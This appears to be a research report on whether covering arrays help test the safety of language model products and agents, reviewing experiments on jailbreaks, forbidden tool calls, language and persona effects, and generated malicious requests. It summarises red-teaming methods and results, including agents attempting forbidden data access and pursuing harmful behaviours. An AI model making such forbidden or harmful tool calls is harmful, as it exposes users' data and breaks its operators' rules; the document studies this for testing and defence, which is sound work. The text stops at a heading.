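# Where covering arrays are still useful in testing the safety of language models and agents

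## Which settings of a language model product can go into a covering array?

A covering array is a table of tests in which, for any t settings, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. The number t is the strength of the array, and combinatorial testing is the general name for testing with such tables. When t = 2, the table includes every pair of values from different settings, and testers call the method pairwise testing. They build the table from an input model. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines this model as a set of parameters, a finite set of values for each parameter, and any constraints among the values. In this report, a parameter is called a factor (such as interface language), a value is called a level (such as Swahili), and a configuration is one choice of level for every factor.

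The menus and flags of ordinary software fit that definition without effort. A product built on a language model has menus and flags too, but free text does much of the steering, and free text has no finite set of values. A setting can go into the table if it passes four tests:

- Listing: the tester can write down all its levels.
- Control: the tester can set each level exactly.
- Constancy: a level means the same thing in every row.
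- Offer: the deployed product gives its users the same levels.

Each test is needed to support the claim that a finished array covers every pair of setting levels in the product. Without a full list of levels, "every pair" is undefined. Without exact control, a row may lack pairs that the table lists for it. If "Hindi" means one thing in row 3 and another in row 17, a clean result in row 3 is no evidence about row 17. If customers cannot choose a level, the array describes a laboratory variant of the product.

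### Menus, switches and text

Individual tools are the easiest settings to include in a covering array. A browser, for example, is either on or off, and both testers and customers can switch it. Live pages change from day to day, so testers serve stored pages to keep the browser's content constant. Permission toggles can also be included, provided that the tester keeps them separate from the tool set. Removing the email tool takes it off the model's list of tools, but a model that has the tool without permission can still try to send an email, which the product then blocks. A row marked "email off" should specify which of these two levels applies.

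An approval mode has three settings (the product asks the user before every action, before risky ones, or never) and meets the listing, control and offer criteria. In an automated test, however, something has to answer the prompts, and if a script approves everything, "ask every time" lets through the same actions as "never ask". The tester therefore has to use one rule for answering prompts across the whole table. The memory switch also meets the criteria, but an empty memory and one with a year of notes are different conditions, so the tester has to restore the same notes before each row.

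Language can go into a covering array if the translations are checked and kept fixed, but a single language setting can easily combine several factors. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) varied the language of the request, the retrieved web page and the answer one at a time, and the three had different effects. A setting such as "Hindi" therefore needs a definition, for instance a Hindi interface, request and answer with English web pages. Translation also adds some noise. Two judge models in that study rated between 86.5% and 100% of the translated requests as adequate, depending on the language and the judge.

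The instructions an operator might write can't all be listed as levels in a covering array. An operator is the company or developer who deploys the model, and its instructions include more than the system prompt. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) names context files, skills, subagents, hooks, settings and rules as mechanisms that steer an agent in the same way as a system prompt. A tester can pick three sample prompts as levels, but the array then covers only those three texts, and other operators will write different ones. The messages users might type can't all be listed either. They belong to the scenario, the situation and task that the product meets in a test, and a tester would have to describe them by features.

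A persona preset is the doubtful case. It is a menu item such as "Tutor", so it meets the listing, control and offer criteria, but it stands for a paragraph of free text that the vendor can rewrite at any time. How the product applies the persona also matters. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a highly conscientious persona was among the safest when set by a prompt. When personas were set by activation steering, which alters the model's internal states directly, the same persona gave the highest rate of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. A persona's effect also changes during a conversation. In *Persistent Personas* (2025), models with an assigned persona at first followed harmful requests more often than the same models without one, and also refused harmless requests more often. Over a long dialogue, their handling of unsafe requests became more like that of the models without a persona.

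A preset can go into the table if the tester records the exact text behind it, how the product applies it and the length of the conversation, and reruns the rows when any of these changes. The results apply only to that version of the preset. A "custom persona" box stays out because customers write the text themselves, which makes it operator text.

### An assistant with eight settings

An office assistant might have six languages (English, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese, Swahili), four persona presets (Default, Concise, Companion, and Tutor for schoolchildren), three approval modes (ask always, ask for risky actions, ask never) and five on/off switches (browser, code execution, email sending, file writing, memory). These settings give 6 × 4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 2,304 configurations.

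The number of pairs is much smaller, at 224. The three menus give 24 + 18 + 12 = 54 pairs among themselves, their 13 levels combine with the 10 switch levels to give 130, and the switches give another 40 among themselves. Each row covers 28 of these, one for each pair of the eight factors. But a row holds only one language and one persona, so covering the 24 pairs of language and persona takes at least 24 rows. By the same argument, a 3-way array, which must cover 1,212 three-way combinations, needs at least 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 rows.

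The number of rows therefore depends mostly on the settings with the most options. A seventh language would add at least four rows to the pairwise array, while extra on/off settings add very few. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes an array in which six tests, out of 1,024 possible assignments, cover all pairs of values for ten on/off parameters. A tester who wants a shorter table should first check whether every language and every preset needs its own rows.

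### Constraints, stated and implied

Real products do not offer every combination of settings. Suppose the assistant sends email through a webmail page, so email requires the browser, and the vendor never gives the Tutor preset a browser. The first constraint forbids the pair "email on, browser off", and the second forbids the pair "Tutor, browser on".

Together, the two rules forbid a third pair that neither states, Tutor with email on, because Tutor turns the browser off and email can't be on without the browser. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019) call this an implicit constraint in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*. With all three pairs excluded, 221 pairs remain to be covered. The number of permitted configurations falls by more, from 2,304 to 1,440, because the email rule removes 576 and the Tutor rule another 288.

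The array still needs at least 24 rows, and 24 are enough. Each cell in the following array is one test and lists the approval mode, then the switches that are on. All other switches are off.

| | Default | Concise | Companion | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | always; browser, email | risky; files, memory | never; browser, code, memory | always; code, files |
| Spanish | risky; browser | never; browser, email, files, memory | always; code, memory | risky; code, files |
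| Hindi | never; none | always; browser, files, memory | risky; browser, email, code, memory | never; code, files |
| Chinese | always; all five | risky; code | never; browser, files | always; memory |
| Portuguese | risky; browser, code, files, memory | never; browser, email, code | always; files | risky; memory |
| Swahili | never; code, files, memory | always; browser, code | risky; browser, email, files | never; memory |

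The 24 cells include every permitted pair but not every permitted triple. For example, no cell combines Hindi, the Default preset and a browser, although that combination is permitted.

Four of the cells also show a subtler kind of constraint. In Hindi with the Default preset, and in Chinese, Portuguese and Swahili with Tutor, none of the four action tools is on, so the approval mode has no effect. Wu and colleagues call this a shielding constraint. The usual remedy is to give the factor an extra void level, "not applicable", which it must take in such rows. This table loses no coverage by omitting that level, because every pair that involves an approval mode also occurs in a cell with at least one action tool on, but a generated table is not guaranteed to have this property.

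Software that generates covering arrays handles constraints in several ways. The oldest is to rewrite the model so that the conflict disappears. For example, browser and email can merge into one factor with three levels (both off, browser only, both on), so no row can break the email rule. This works for a handful of constraints but takes manual effort. Many modern generators check for conflicts while they fill in each row, some by comparing the partial row with a list of forbidden combinations. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, in *Constraint Handling In Combinatorial Test Generation Using Forbidden Tuples*, reduce that list to minimum forbidden tuples, those that contain no smaller forbidden combination, and use them to check both partial and complete tests. The list has to include combinations that are forbidden only by implication. A generator given only the two stated rules could put Tutor and email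 in the same row and then find no legal value for the browser.

Other generators translate the constraints into a logical formula and use a general-purpose solver to check whether a partial row can still become valid. Another widely used approach expresses the whole construction as a constraint satisfaction problem and runs an existing solver on it. Only a few generators repair invalid rows afterwards. The choice of method can greatly affect speed. Wu and colleagues cite a case in which suitable constraint handling cut one algorithm's running time from hours to seconds. Support for constraints was also limited when they wrote, as only 32% of the studies on generating test suites up to 2018 handled them. Serra and colleagues point out that forbidden pairs turn pairwise covering from an easy problem into an NP-hard one, so no known method finds the smallest table quickly in every case. This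 hardly matters for eight settings, but testers of a product with hundreds have to accept a table somewhat longer than the minimum.

If the tester omits the constraint that email requires the browser, the array may include a row with email on and the browser off. If the product fails to start with those settings, the test run loses all 28 pairs in that row, including permitted pairs that may appear in no other row. Wu and colleagues call this the masking effect. An agent product may instead start with email disabled and give no warning, which is worse because the tester then records a safe result for a configuration that never ran.

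### Language models as drafters of the input model

People do most of the work of writing an input model, and Wu and colleagues found few automated techniques for identifying constraints. Test designers who have tried using language models report that the models easily supply factors and levels in common testing situations, but that designers have to prompt for further use cases to get interactions and constraints. These first experiences support using a language model to write a first draft of the input model.

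*RECON* (2026), a framework for constraint analysis outside combinatorial testing, gives some idea of the error rate. It compares constraints written by language models with a known correct set. GPT-4o had the highest precision, between 88.2% and 96.2% depending on the complexity of the cases, which means that roughly one constraint in nine was wrong at the lower end.

A missing constraint produces rows in the covering array that cannot run, which somebody usually notices, but an invented constraint removes permitted combinations and the array still counts as complete. If a language model drafts the input model for the office assistant and adds a plausible but false rule that Companion never has file writing, no test in the array will reveal the mistake. Someone who knows the product should therefore check each drafted constraint against it, and lean towards deleting a rule when in doubt.

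### Do these settings change safety behaviour?

An array of settings is worth building only if the settings matter to safety. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models on simulated jobs in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each field had four or five mock tools and seven scenarios with requests for forbidden data, most of which used a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safety training. All runs in a field shared a base system prompt. The researchers used this prompt alone, with a paragraph telling the model to check authorisation before calling a tool, or with a paragraph urging it to call tools proactively. They crossed these three conditions with two wordings of the request and three enforcement modes, ran each combination three times, and obtained 17,420 usable runs, including controls with legitimate requests.

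They called a run TC-safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. An attempt counted even if it was blocked. Fixed rules classified the runs, so the results contain no noise from a judge model. The rates below are the percentages of runs in the forbidden-data scenarios that were TC-safe.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety paragraph | Tool-use paragraph | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
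| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

One paragraph of operator text changed GPT-5.2's rate from 16% to 73%. Part of the variation comes from how readily a model uses tools. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, and a run without tool calls is safe by definition. Among runs with at least one call, the six models' rates ranged from 11% to 24%. The same effect explains most of DeepSeek's odd result, because DeepSeek made fewer calls when the prompt urged it to make more.

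Operator text had the strongest influence in the experiment, but it fails the listing test and so can't go into a covering array. A tester of the office assistant therefore has to use the same system prompt in all 24 rows, and the results apply only to that prompt. User text causes a similar problem. For GPT-5.2, naming the target tool in the request raised forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in pharmaceuticals, finance and infrastructure, but lowered them by 19 points in employment.

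The enforcement modes are closer to a real permission toggle. One mode left tool calls unmonitored, another logged them, and the third blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool outputs. Blocking had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 points. Under the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the model's answer by 6 to 31 points. Whether a permission setting has a measurable effect therefore depends on which outcome the tester scores.

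That benefit also depended on the prompt, reaching 34 points with the tool-use paragraph but never exceeding 13 with the safety paragraph. For a covering array, this dependence matters more than the size of any single effect, because if every setting acted independently, a tester could try each level once and skip testing pairs.

The effect of language also depends on the system prompt. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 108 unethical workplace requests in five languages under two system prompts. They made each request without social pressure and with five kinds of it, and scored the tool calls in all 194,400 trials. Replacing a prompt that contained ethical instructions with a neutral one raised the overall rate of harmful actions from 2.76% to 13.64%. Under the neutral prompt, 22 of the 30 models did worse in Spanish than in English; under the ethical prompt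 only 10 did, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some of that change is a floor effect, because many models scored zero in both languages once they had ethical instructions. But even with the ethical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B acted harmfully on 1.23% of English requests and 40.22% of Hindi ones. No bilingual reviewer systematically checked the translations, which weakens the comparison between languages more than the comparison between prompts.

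Nawal and colleagues measured how often models fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. Across ten models, the average rate rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in six other languages. A general increase in tool use does not explain the rise, because in four closed-weight models the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both English and Igbo, while the rate for harmful ones went from 39.1% to 73.3%. Translating only the retrieved pages made no consistent difference to how harmful the answers were. A single "language" factor is therefore too coarse, because it combines the language of the request with the language of the retrieved pages.

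Their audit of the harmless answers matters for the oracle, the rule or judge that decides whether a test outcome is acceptable. In four small models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of the audited harmless answers were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model said it had trouble with the language or produced nothing usable. If the oracle counts these failures as "safe" along with the real refusals, the test results will overstate the assistant's safety in its weakest languages.

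Evidence on whether personas affect safety is mixed. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for attacks in the JailbreakBench test set from 53.2% to 70.9%. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues measured how often 16 models wrongly refused harmless tasks under 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. Personas had less influence on more capable models, and the researchers think earlier work overestimated that influence. Demographic personas are not product presets, and wrongful refusal is only one side of safety, so the study doesn't establish whether the Companion or Tutor preset affects safety. It is still a reason to test the presets alone first. If two of the four behave alike, dropping one reduces the pairwise minimum from 24 rows to 18.

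There is less evidence on how the tool switches affect safety. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the browser was not the only difference. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), the cleanest study of switches, measures accuracy on a question-answering task. It covers all 32 on/off configurations of five agent components, including tool use and memory. Over ten repetitions, the agent with tool use alone averaged 0.233 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, and the agent with all five components averaged 0.177. Components can therefore interfere with each other, but it is an open question whether they interfere with refusals in the same way.

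### Published use on agent settings

The nearest published case comes from IBM. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2024) models a system that summarises program code. The factors include the choice of model, the temperature (which controls randomness in the output), the maximum length of the answer, several features of the prompt and the use of comments in the code. A pairwise plan reduced about 200,000 combinations to 12 tests according to the text, or 13 in the printed plan. The aim was to choose a good design before release, judged by the quality of the summaries. The study did not test safety, and the system was not an agent that customers were using.

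No published study appears to have used a covering array to test the safety of a deployed agent across its settings, though one that used another name for the method could easily have been missed. Some work on agent testing comes close. *AgentAssay* (2026), for example, scores a test suite on five dimensions, including the share of intended models that the tests include, and averages the scores. A suite could get a high average without ever having run a particular tool with a particular model.

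The gap probably exists partly because researchers vary few settings at a time and can afford to run every combination. Cartagena and Teixeira combine prompts, wordings and enforcement modes in only 18 ways per scenario, and their whole experiment cost about $120 in fees, less than one cent per run. At that price, running all 2,304 configurations of the office assistant on one scenario would cost about $16, so a 24-row array would save very little money. Longer tasks, real tools and repeated runs raise the price, but human labour is the larger expense. Ackerman and colleagues recommend their method mainly for tests that involve manual steps and human evaluation. They assume 30 samples per configuration and five minutes per judgement, so a reviewer would need 60 hours for the 24 rows and 5,760 hours for the full set.

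## What have t-way designs found when applied to language models?

Since 2023, several research groups have tested language models with t-way designs, which are covering arrays of strength t. Most varied the wording or order of a question, and none tested the settings of a deployed product. They found answers that changed with the wording, prompts that did better than others and, in one project, unsafe replies. Only two groups compared their results with those from the same number of randomly chosen tests, which is necessary before crediting the array with a finding.

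### Synonyms in yes-or-no questions

*Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (Garn, Kampel and Leithner, 2023) appears to report the earliest trial. The researchers took questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with known answers, and treated words as factors and their synonyms as levels. For example, a question with four replaceable words and three choices for each has 81 versions, but nine are enough to include every pair of word choices. The researchers automated the whole process and tested T5 and LLaMA on the pairwise sets.

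The oracle was the answer BoolQ already gives for the original question. Nobody has to label the new sentences, but the method relies on the synonyms keeping the meaning. If a program replaces "hot" with "warm", a question about hot dogs becomes one about warm dogs, and the model can answer it correctly and still fail the test.

According to a summary in *Using Combinatorial Testing for Prompt Engineering of LLMs in Medicine* (Perko, Nica and Wotawa, 2024), accuracy on the new sentences was about the same as on the originals. But accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. If ten of 100 questions go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, although the model has contradicted itself 20 times. The trial is good evidence that a tester can automate pairwise rewording, but not that pairwise rewording exposes faults. Both models are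 also several generations old.

### One patient and 24 prompts

Perko and colleagues ran their own trial on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They built medical prompts from four components:

- an opening phrase that introduces the symptoms (4 levels)
- the kind of diagnosis requested (6 levels)
- an instruction to consider the patient's age and gender (2 levels)
- a constraint on the form of the answer, such as "be concise" (4 levels)

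Each component can be left out, which counts as one of its levels. The full product is 4 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 192 prompts, matching the paper's total. A pairwise set needs at least 6 × 4 = 24 rows, which is the size of the paper's set.

Every prompt described the same patient, a woman with fluid discharge from the breast and a firm, painless lump. NetDoktor, a symptom checker that medical professionals maintain, gave three diagnoses for this case: breast cancer, a cyst and mastopathy (a benign change in breast tissue). The score for each prompt was the number of these diagnoses in GPT-4o's answer. One answer included all three, 15 included two and eight included one.

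Perko and colleagues conclude that results depend on well-formulated prompts. Sorting their published scores by the kind of diagnosis requested suggests a simpler explanation.

| Diagnosis requested | Matches out of 3, in the four rows with this request |
|---|---|
| No specific request | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| A probable diagnosis | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| A differential diagnosis | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| An emergency diagnosis | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
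| The three most likely diagnoses | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| The ten most likely diagnoses | 2, 2, 3, 2 |

The winning prompt asked for ten diagnoses, and the score has no penalty for extra ones. The other components made little difference, with the average ranging only from 1.5 to 1.8 across the opening phrases and from 1.7 to 1.8 across the constraints on form. There is also little sign in the scores that the components affect one another, so six prompts, one for each kind of request, would probably have revealed the same pattern.

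The trial compares prompts but doesn't test for faults. Testing for faults would require a rule that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, such as requiring every answer to mention breast cancer. The overlap score can't serve as that rule, because a model that follows a request for a single diagnosis can get at most one match out of three. The paper also reports only one score per prompt, so the top-scoring prompt might score lower if run again.

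The array saved very little money here. At the prices of the time, the researchers estimate $0.19 per patient for the 24 pairwise prompts and $1.53 for all 192. For DDXPlus, a collection of 134,530 cases, they estimate totals of $25,767 and $206,134. But a tester with that many cases doesn't need 24 prompts for each. One randomly chosen prompt per patient would cost about $1,070 and would still include every pair of components about 5,600 times or more.

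### IBM's method for choosing a design

Ackerman and colleagues at IBM made their pairwise plan to compare designs of a code-summarising system. After people score the summaries for each row, the developer can pick the best row or fit a logistic regression to estimate how much each factor raises or lowers the chance of a good summary.

The regression needs far more rows than a single pairwise plan contains. To separate the effects of 15 factors, the researchers generated 20 pairwise plans and pooled them into 265 different rows. With 30 scores per row, that makes 7,950 scores, which would take over 660 hours at five minutes each.

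They demonstrated the analysis on synthetic scores, so their paper describes a method but reports no trial on a language model. The demonstration also shows that the analysis can report effects that don't exist. The simulation gave each row a random success rate regardless of its settings, so no factor had any real influence. Yet the regression marked nine of the 15 factors as statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone should produce fewer than one. The choice of model and the temperature appeared to have the strongest effects.

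The likely cause is that the regression treats 30 scores from one row as independent evidence about that row's settings. But the scores share one success rate, and if that rate is high by luck, the regression attributes part of it to every setting in the row. A tester can avoid the error by analysing one average per row, or by using a statistical model that allows for differences between rows. Scoring the same row more often doesn't help, because there are too few different rows.

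Thirty scores per row are too few to determine which of two good designs is better. In the first simulated plan, the top row scored 30 out of 30 and the runner-up scored 29, a difference that was far from statistically significant.

### Reordering the answer options

*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options are reordered. A change would suggest a fault, because a model that knows the answer should pick it whatever the order. Four options have 24 possible orders, and the researchers used a sequence covering array to choose among them.

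A sequence covering array is a list of orderings in which any t items appear in every possible order at least once, though not necessarily next to each other. With four options and t = 3, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ordered triples. Each ordering contains four of them (ADBC, for example, contains A-D-B, A-D-C, A-B-C and D-B-C), so at least six orderings are needed. The array in the study has exactly six, and each triple occurs in only one of them: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB.

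The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on questions from eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, presenting each question in its original order and in six reorderings. They counted a question as unstable if the model's choice in any reordering differed from its choice in the original order, whether or not either choice was correct.

| Subject | Questions | Correct in original order | Unstable | Different answer in at least 3 of 6 |
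|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 234 | 88% | 21% | 10% |
| US foreign policy | 100 | 86% | 29% | 13% |
| Geography | 198 | 83% | 30% | 14% |
| Prehistory | 324 | 73% | 45% | 26% |
| Philosophy | 311 | 72% | 50% | 25% |
| Business ethics | 100 | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| College computer science | 98 | 54% | 79% | 51% |
| Algebra | 100 | 21% | 98% | 85% |

Across all eight subjects, 678 of 1,465 questions (46%) were unstable. Instability rose steadily as accuracy fell, which suggests that much of it came from guessing. In algebra, the model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, and random guesses would almost never land on the same option seven times in a row. The marketing result is more worrying, because the model did well there and still changed its answer on one question in five.

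These percentages come from a model that is long out of date, and they don't show how sensitive current models are to the order of options. Other researchers had found order sensitivity without covering arrays. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite Gupta and colleagues, who compared the original questions with two random shuffles, and Li and colleagues, who compared only two orders, ABCD and BACD. The covering array may therefore help by finding more unstable questions with the same number of queries.

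### Were six chosen orderings better than six random ones?

To test the array's efficiency, the researchers ran all 23 reorderings on four of the subjects. A daily limit on requests to the model prevented them from finishing the other four. In business ethics, the full set found 70 unstable questions and the six-row array found 63, or 90%. The array found 78% of the unstable questions in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science and 100% in algebra.

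Finding 90% of the unstable questions with about a quarter of the queries sounds impressive, but the study had no random baseline. Six reorderings drawn at random from the 23 would also find most unstable questions. If h of the 23 reorderings change the model's answer, the chance that a random six includes at least one of them is

1 − C(23 − h, 6) / C(23, 6),

where C(n, 6) is the number of ways to choose six items from n.

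| Reorderings that change the answer (out of 23) | Chance that six random ones include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 6 | 88% |
| 12 | over 99% |

Random choice would therefore match the array's 90% in business ethics if a typical unstable question had six or seven reorderings that change the answer. This is quite plausible, since for 39 of the 63 questions found with the array, the answer changed in at least half of its rows. An array could have a real advantage on questions where only one to three reorderings matter, but the published figures don't show how many of these there were. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't claim that the array did better than random choice, and their trial shouldn't be cited as evidence that it did.

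The array also leaves gaps in the positions each answer text takes, and position probably matters more than the order of triples. Li and colleagues found that models prefer certain positions, and Zheng and colleagues traced the preference mainly to the option letters. In this experiment the letters stay in place while the answer texts move, so a text's position and letter change together. The six orderings never put texts B or C second, or texts A or D third. If a model tends to overlook the third option and the correct answer is text D, the weakness may go unnoticed, because neither the original question nor any of the six reorderings puts D third.

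Four orderings are enough to put every text in every position: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. One of these is the original, so the tester needs three extra queries instead of six. This set covers fewer ordered triples, but it fits the suspected cause better. A covering array guarantees coverage only of the property it was built for, so the tester has to choose that property with a likely fault in mind.

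Randomness in the model's answers complicates the comparison further. The researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave different answers to the same ordering. For example, all 100 algebra questions got a usable answer in the original order during the six-row run, but two of them did not during the full run and were excluded. The researchers suggest requiring each ordered triple to appear in more than one row, which means raising the array's index λ, the minimum number of rows for each triple, above 1.

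Such noise makes the full set look more sensitive than it is. A model might give its usual answer to a question 97% of the time, regardless of order. If it gives that answer to the original, the chance of at least one different answer is 17% in six further queries and 50% in 23. Some of the seven extra questions that the full set found in business ethics may be due to this noise.

A second result in the study is also weaker than it looks. When the researchers counted only questions where at least half of the reorderings changed the answer, the six-row array did marginally better than the full set, even though it is part of that set and can't contain more information. The thresholds were three out of six and 12 out of 23, and a small sample is more likely to reach such a threshold by luck. If ten of the 23 reorderings change the answer, the question misses the full set's threshold, but a random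 six of the 23 would include at least three of those ten 54% of the time.

### Blurred pictures and misspelt questions

A proper comparison with random choice appeared in *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which studied models that answer questions about pictures. It disturbed each picture in one of five ways, such as blur or added noise, and each question in one of five ways, such as typing errors or odd spacing, with four strengths for every disturbance. The kind and strength of the picture disturbance and the kind and strength of the text disturbance make four factors, which give 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 combinations.

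The study ran all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions and four models, so its results show exactly which failures any smaller set of those tests would have missed. The analysis covers only questions that a model answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single disturbances. Any remaining failure therefore came from a picture disturbance and a text disturbance acting together, which is the kind of fault combinatorial testing was designed to find.

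Such faults were common. In three of the models, between 21% and 29% of the questions that passed every test with one change at a time failed under at least one combination of changes. In the oldest model, BLIP-2, 61% did. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained a few misread characters, but it answered "Brown" when both happened at once.

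The table below shows the percentage of these vulnerable questions that each method found with 25 queries per question. The pairwise figures are averages over 64 different arrays.

| Model | Random choice | Pairwise arrays | Strongest disturbances first | Order learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46 | 51 | 61 | 66 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40 | 55 | 68 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43 | 53 | 65 | 80 |
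| Qwen3-VL | 44 | 57 | 68 | 80 |

The arrays beat random choice on all four models, by between 6 and 15 points. This is partly because a 25-row array includes each of the 25 pairings of a picture disturbance with a text disturbance exactly once, while 25 random draws include only about 16 of them on average. The comparison may slightly overstate the arrays' advantage, because some disturbances leave a short question unchanged, and the researchers replaced these duplicates with the strongest remaining disturbances.

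Testing the strongest disturbances first found more vulnerable questions on every model than even the best of the 64 arrays. Like an array, this order tests all 25 pairings early, but at strengths where failure is more likely. An array uses many rows on weak disturbances because it has to include every strength with every level of the other factors.

The arrays missed almost half of the vulnerable questions even though every fault involved a combination. Wan and Wang explain that failures occur at particular settings of all four factors. Blur and misread characters may cause an error only at certain strengths of each, and a pairwise array isn't guaranteed to include the exact combination of all four settings that fails. An array of strength 4 would include it, but with four factors that means running all 400 combinations.

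The best method ranked the 400 combinations by how often they had caused failures in the other three models, on different pictures, and tested the highest-ranked ones first. This requires a complete set of results from older models, which takes hundreds of thousands of queries to collect from scratch. A company that keeps its past evaluation results already has something similar.

The trial is limited as evidence about safety because the models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the errors are wrong answers about pictures. The failures were also unusually repeatable because the researchers switched off random sampling of the output. When they reran the failures of the two Qwen models, about 90% occurred again. A single query per row would be less informative for an assistant whose answers vary between attempts.

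### The one comparison on unsafe replies

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-way design with random choice for testing safety. The study described malicious requests by eight features, including harm category, politeness, slang, persuasion technique and typing errors. A language model turned each combination of features into a request, six other models answered it, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were safe.

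The researchers ran each method six times, for two hours each time. They compared the 4-way design and random choice with ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through a table of feature combinations, and with their own guided search. The guided search starts with random combinations, keeps those that drew the least safe answers, and recombines and alters them to produce the next round of tests.

The 4-way design had no clear advantage over random choice. ASTRAL did better than both on two of the six models, but otherwise the researchers call the three methods largely comparable. They conclude that coverage brought limited benefit on this task. Guided search found more failures on every model. On average, its share of failing tests was 2.2 times that of the best alternative. That share ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B.

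A covering array might still find a wider variety of failures, which would be useful even if it didn't find more of them. To check this, Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures by similarity and measured the percentage of groups in which each method found at least one failure.

| Model | Guided search | 4-way design | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 91 | 93 |
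| Qwen 3-8B | 86 | 91 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79 | 88 | 89 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 90 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79 | 89 | 89 |

The 4-way design never reached more groups than random choice, probably because each run contained so many tests, about 1,000. If each of the eight features has five levels, 1,000 random tests already include practically every pair, more than 99.9% of three-way combinations and about 80% of four-way combinations, so the two methods covered much the same combinations. The arrays did beat random choice in the trial by Wan and Wang, where the budget was only 25 queries.

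Another likely reason is that a level such as "slangy" has no fixed wording, so the model that writes the requests may express it strongly in one test and hardly at all in another. The researchers acknowledge that the generated text may not exactly match the intended features. The actual requests can therefore miss some of the combinations in the array.

Guided search's lead may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o-mini both scored answers to steer the search and, with a different prompt, classified which ones were failures. Its F1 score against labelled examples, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.79 out of 1. A search for low safety scores will also tend to find answers that GPT-4o-mini misclassifies as unsafe, while the 4-way design and random choice don't favour such answers.

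The same study included two in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, one of them an industrial system from BMW. Guided search again found more failures than the 4-way design or random choice, and those two methods found almost the same variety of failures. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 18 combinations of systems and models, with over a million tests. Guided search beat random and combinatorial methods in nearly all 18 combinations.

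The original search kept returning to the areas with the most failures, so it exposed only a narrow range of failures. The extension also introduces a version that rewards tests that differ from those already in its archive. This version found fewer failures than the original search but more types of failure in all five systems. Variety was the most plausible remaining reason to use a 4-way design on this task, and guided search can now provide it too.

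### The 2026 workshop

In its 2026 call for papers, the annual International Workshop on Combinatorial Testing claims that combinatorial testing of software is more efficient and effective than random testing. It lists AI systems among its topics and asks for thorough comparisons with other methods.

The workshop took place in May 2026 as part of ICST, a conference on software testing in Daejeon, South Korea. Its session on AI had three papers, on validation and feature reduction in machine learning, tests for classifiers that assign several labels at once, and generative AI as an assistant for combinatorial testers. Judging by the titles, none applied a t-way design to a language model. Chandrasekaran co-wrote the paper on AI assistants, and Perko and Wotawa contributed a benchmark of tools that generate covering arrays.

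## What have t-way designs found in automated driving tests?

Engineers began testing driving software with covering arrays years before anyone tried them on language models. Driving software also suits the method better, because a simulator can run thousands of traffic scenarios and a collision is easy to recognise. Even so, the results only partly support covering arrays. When researchers compared a pairwise array, random selection and guided search, using about the same number of tests for each, guided search caused by far the most crashes, while the array usually found more kinds of crash.

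### From a description of the road to a test

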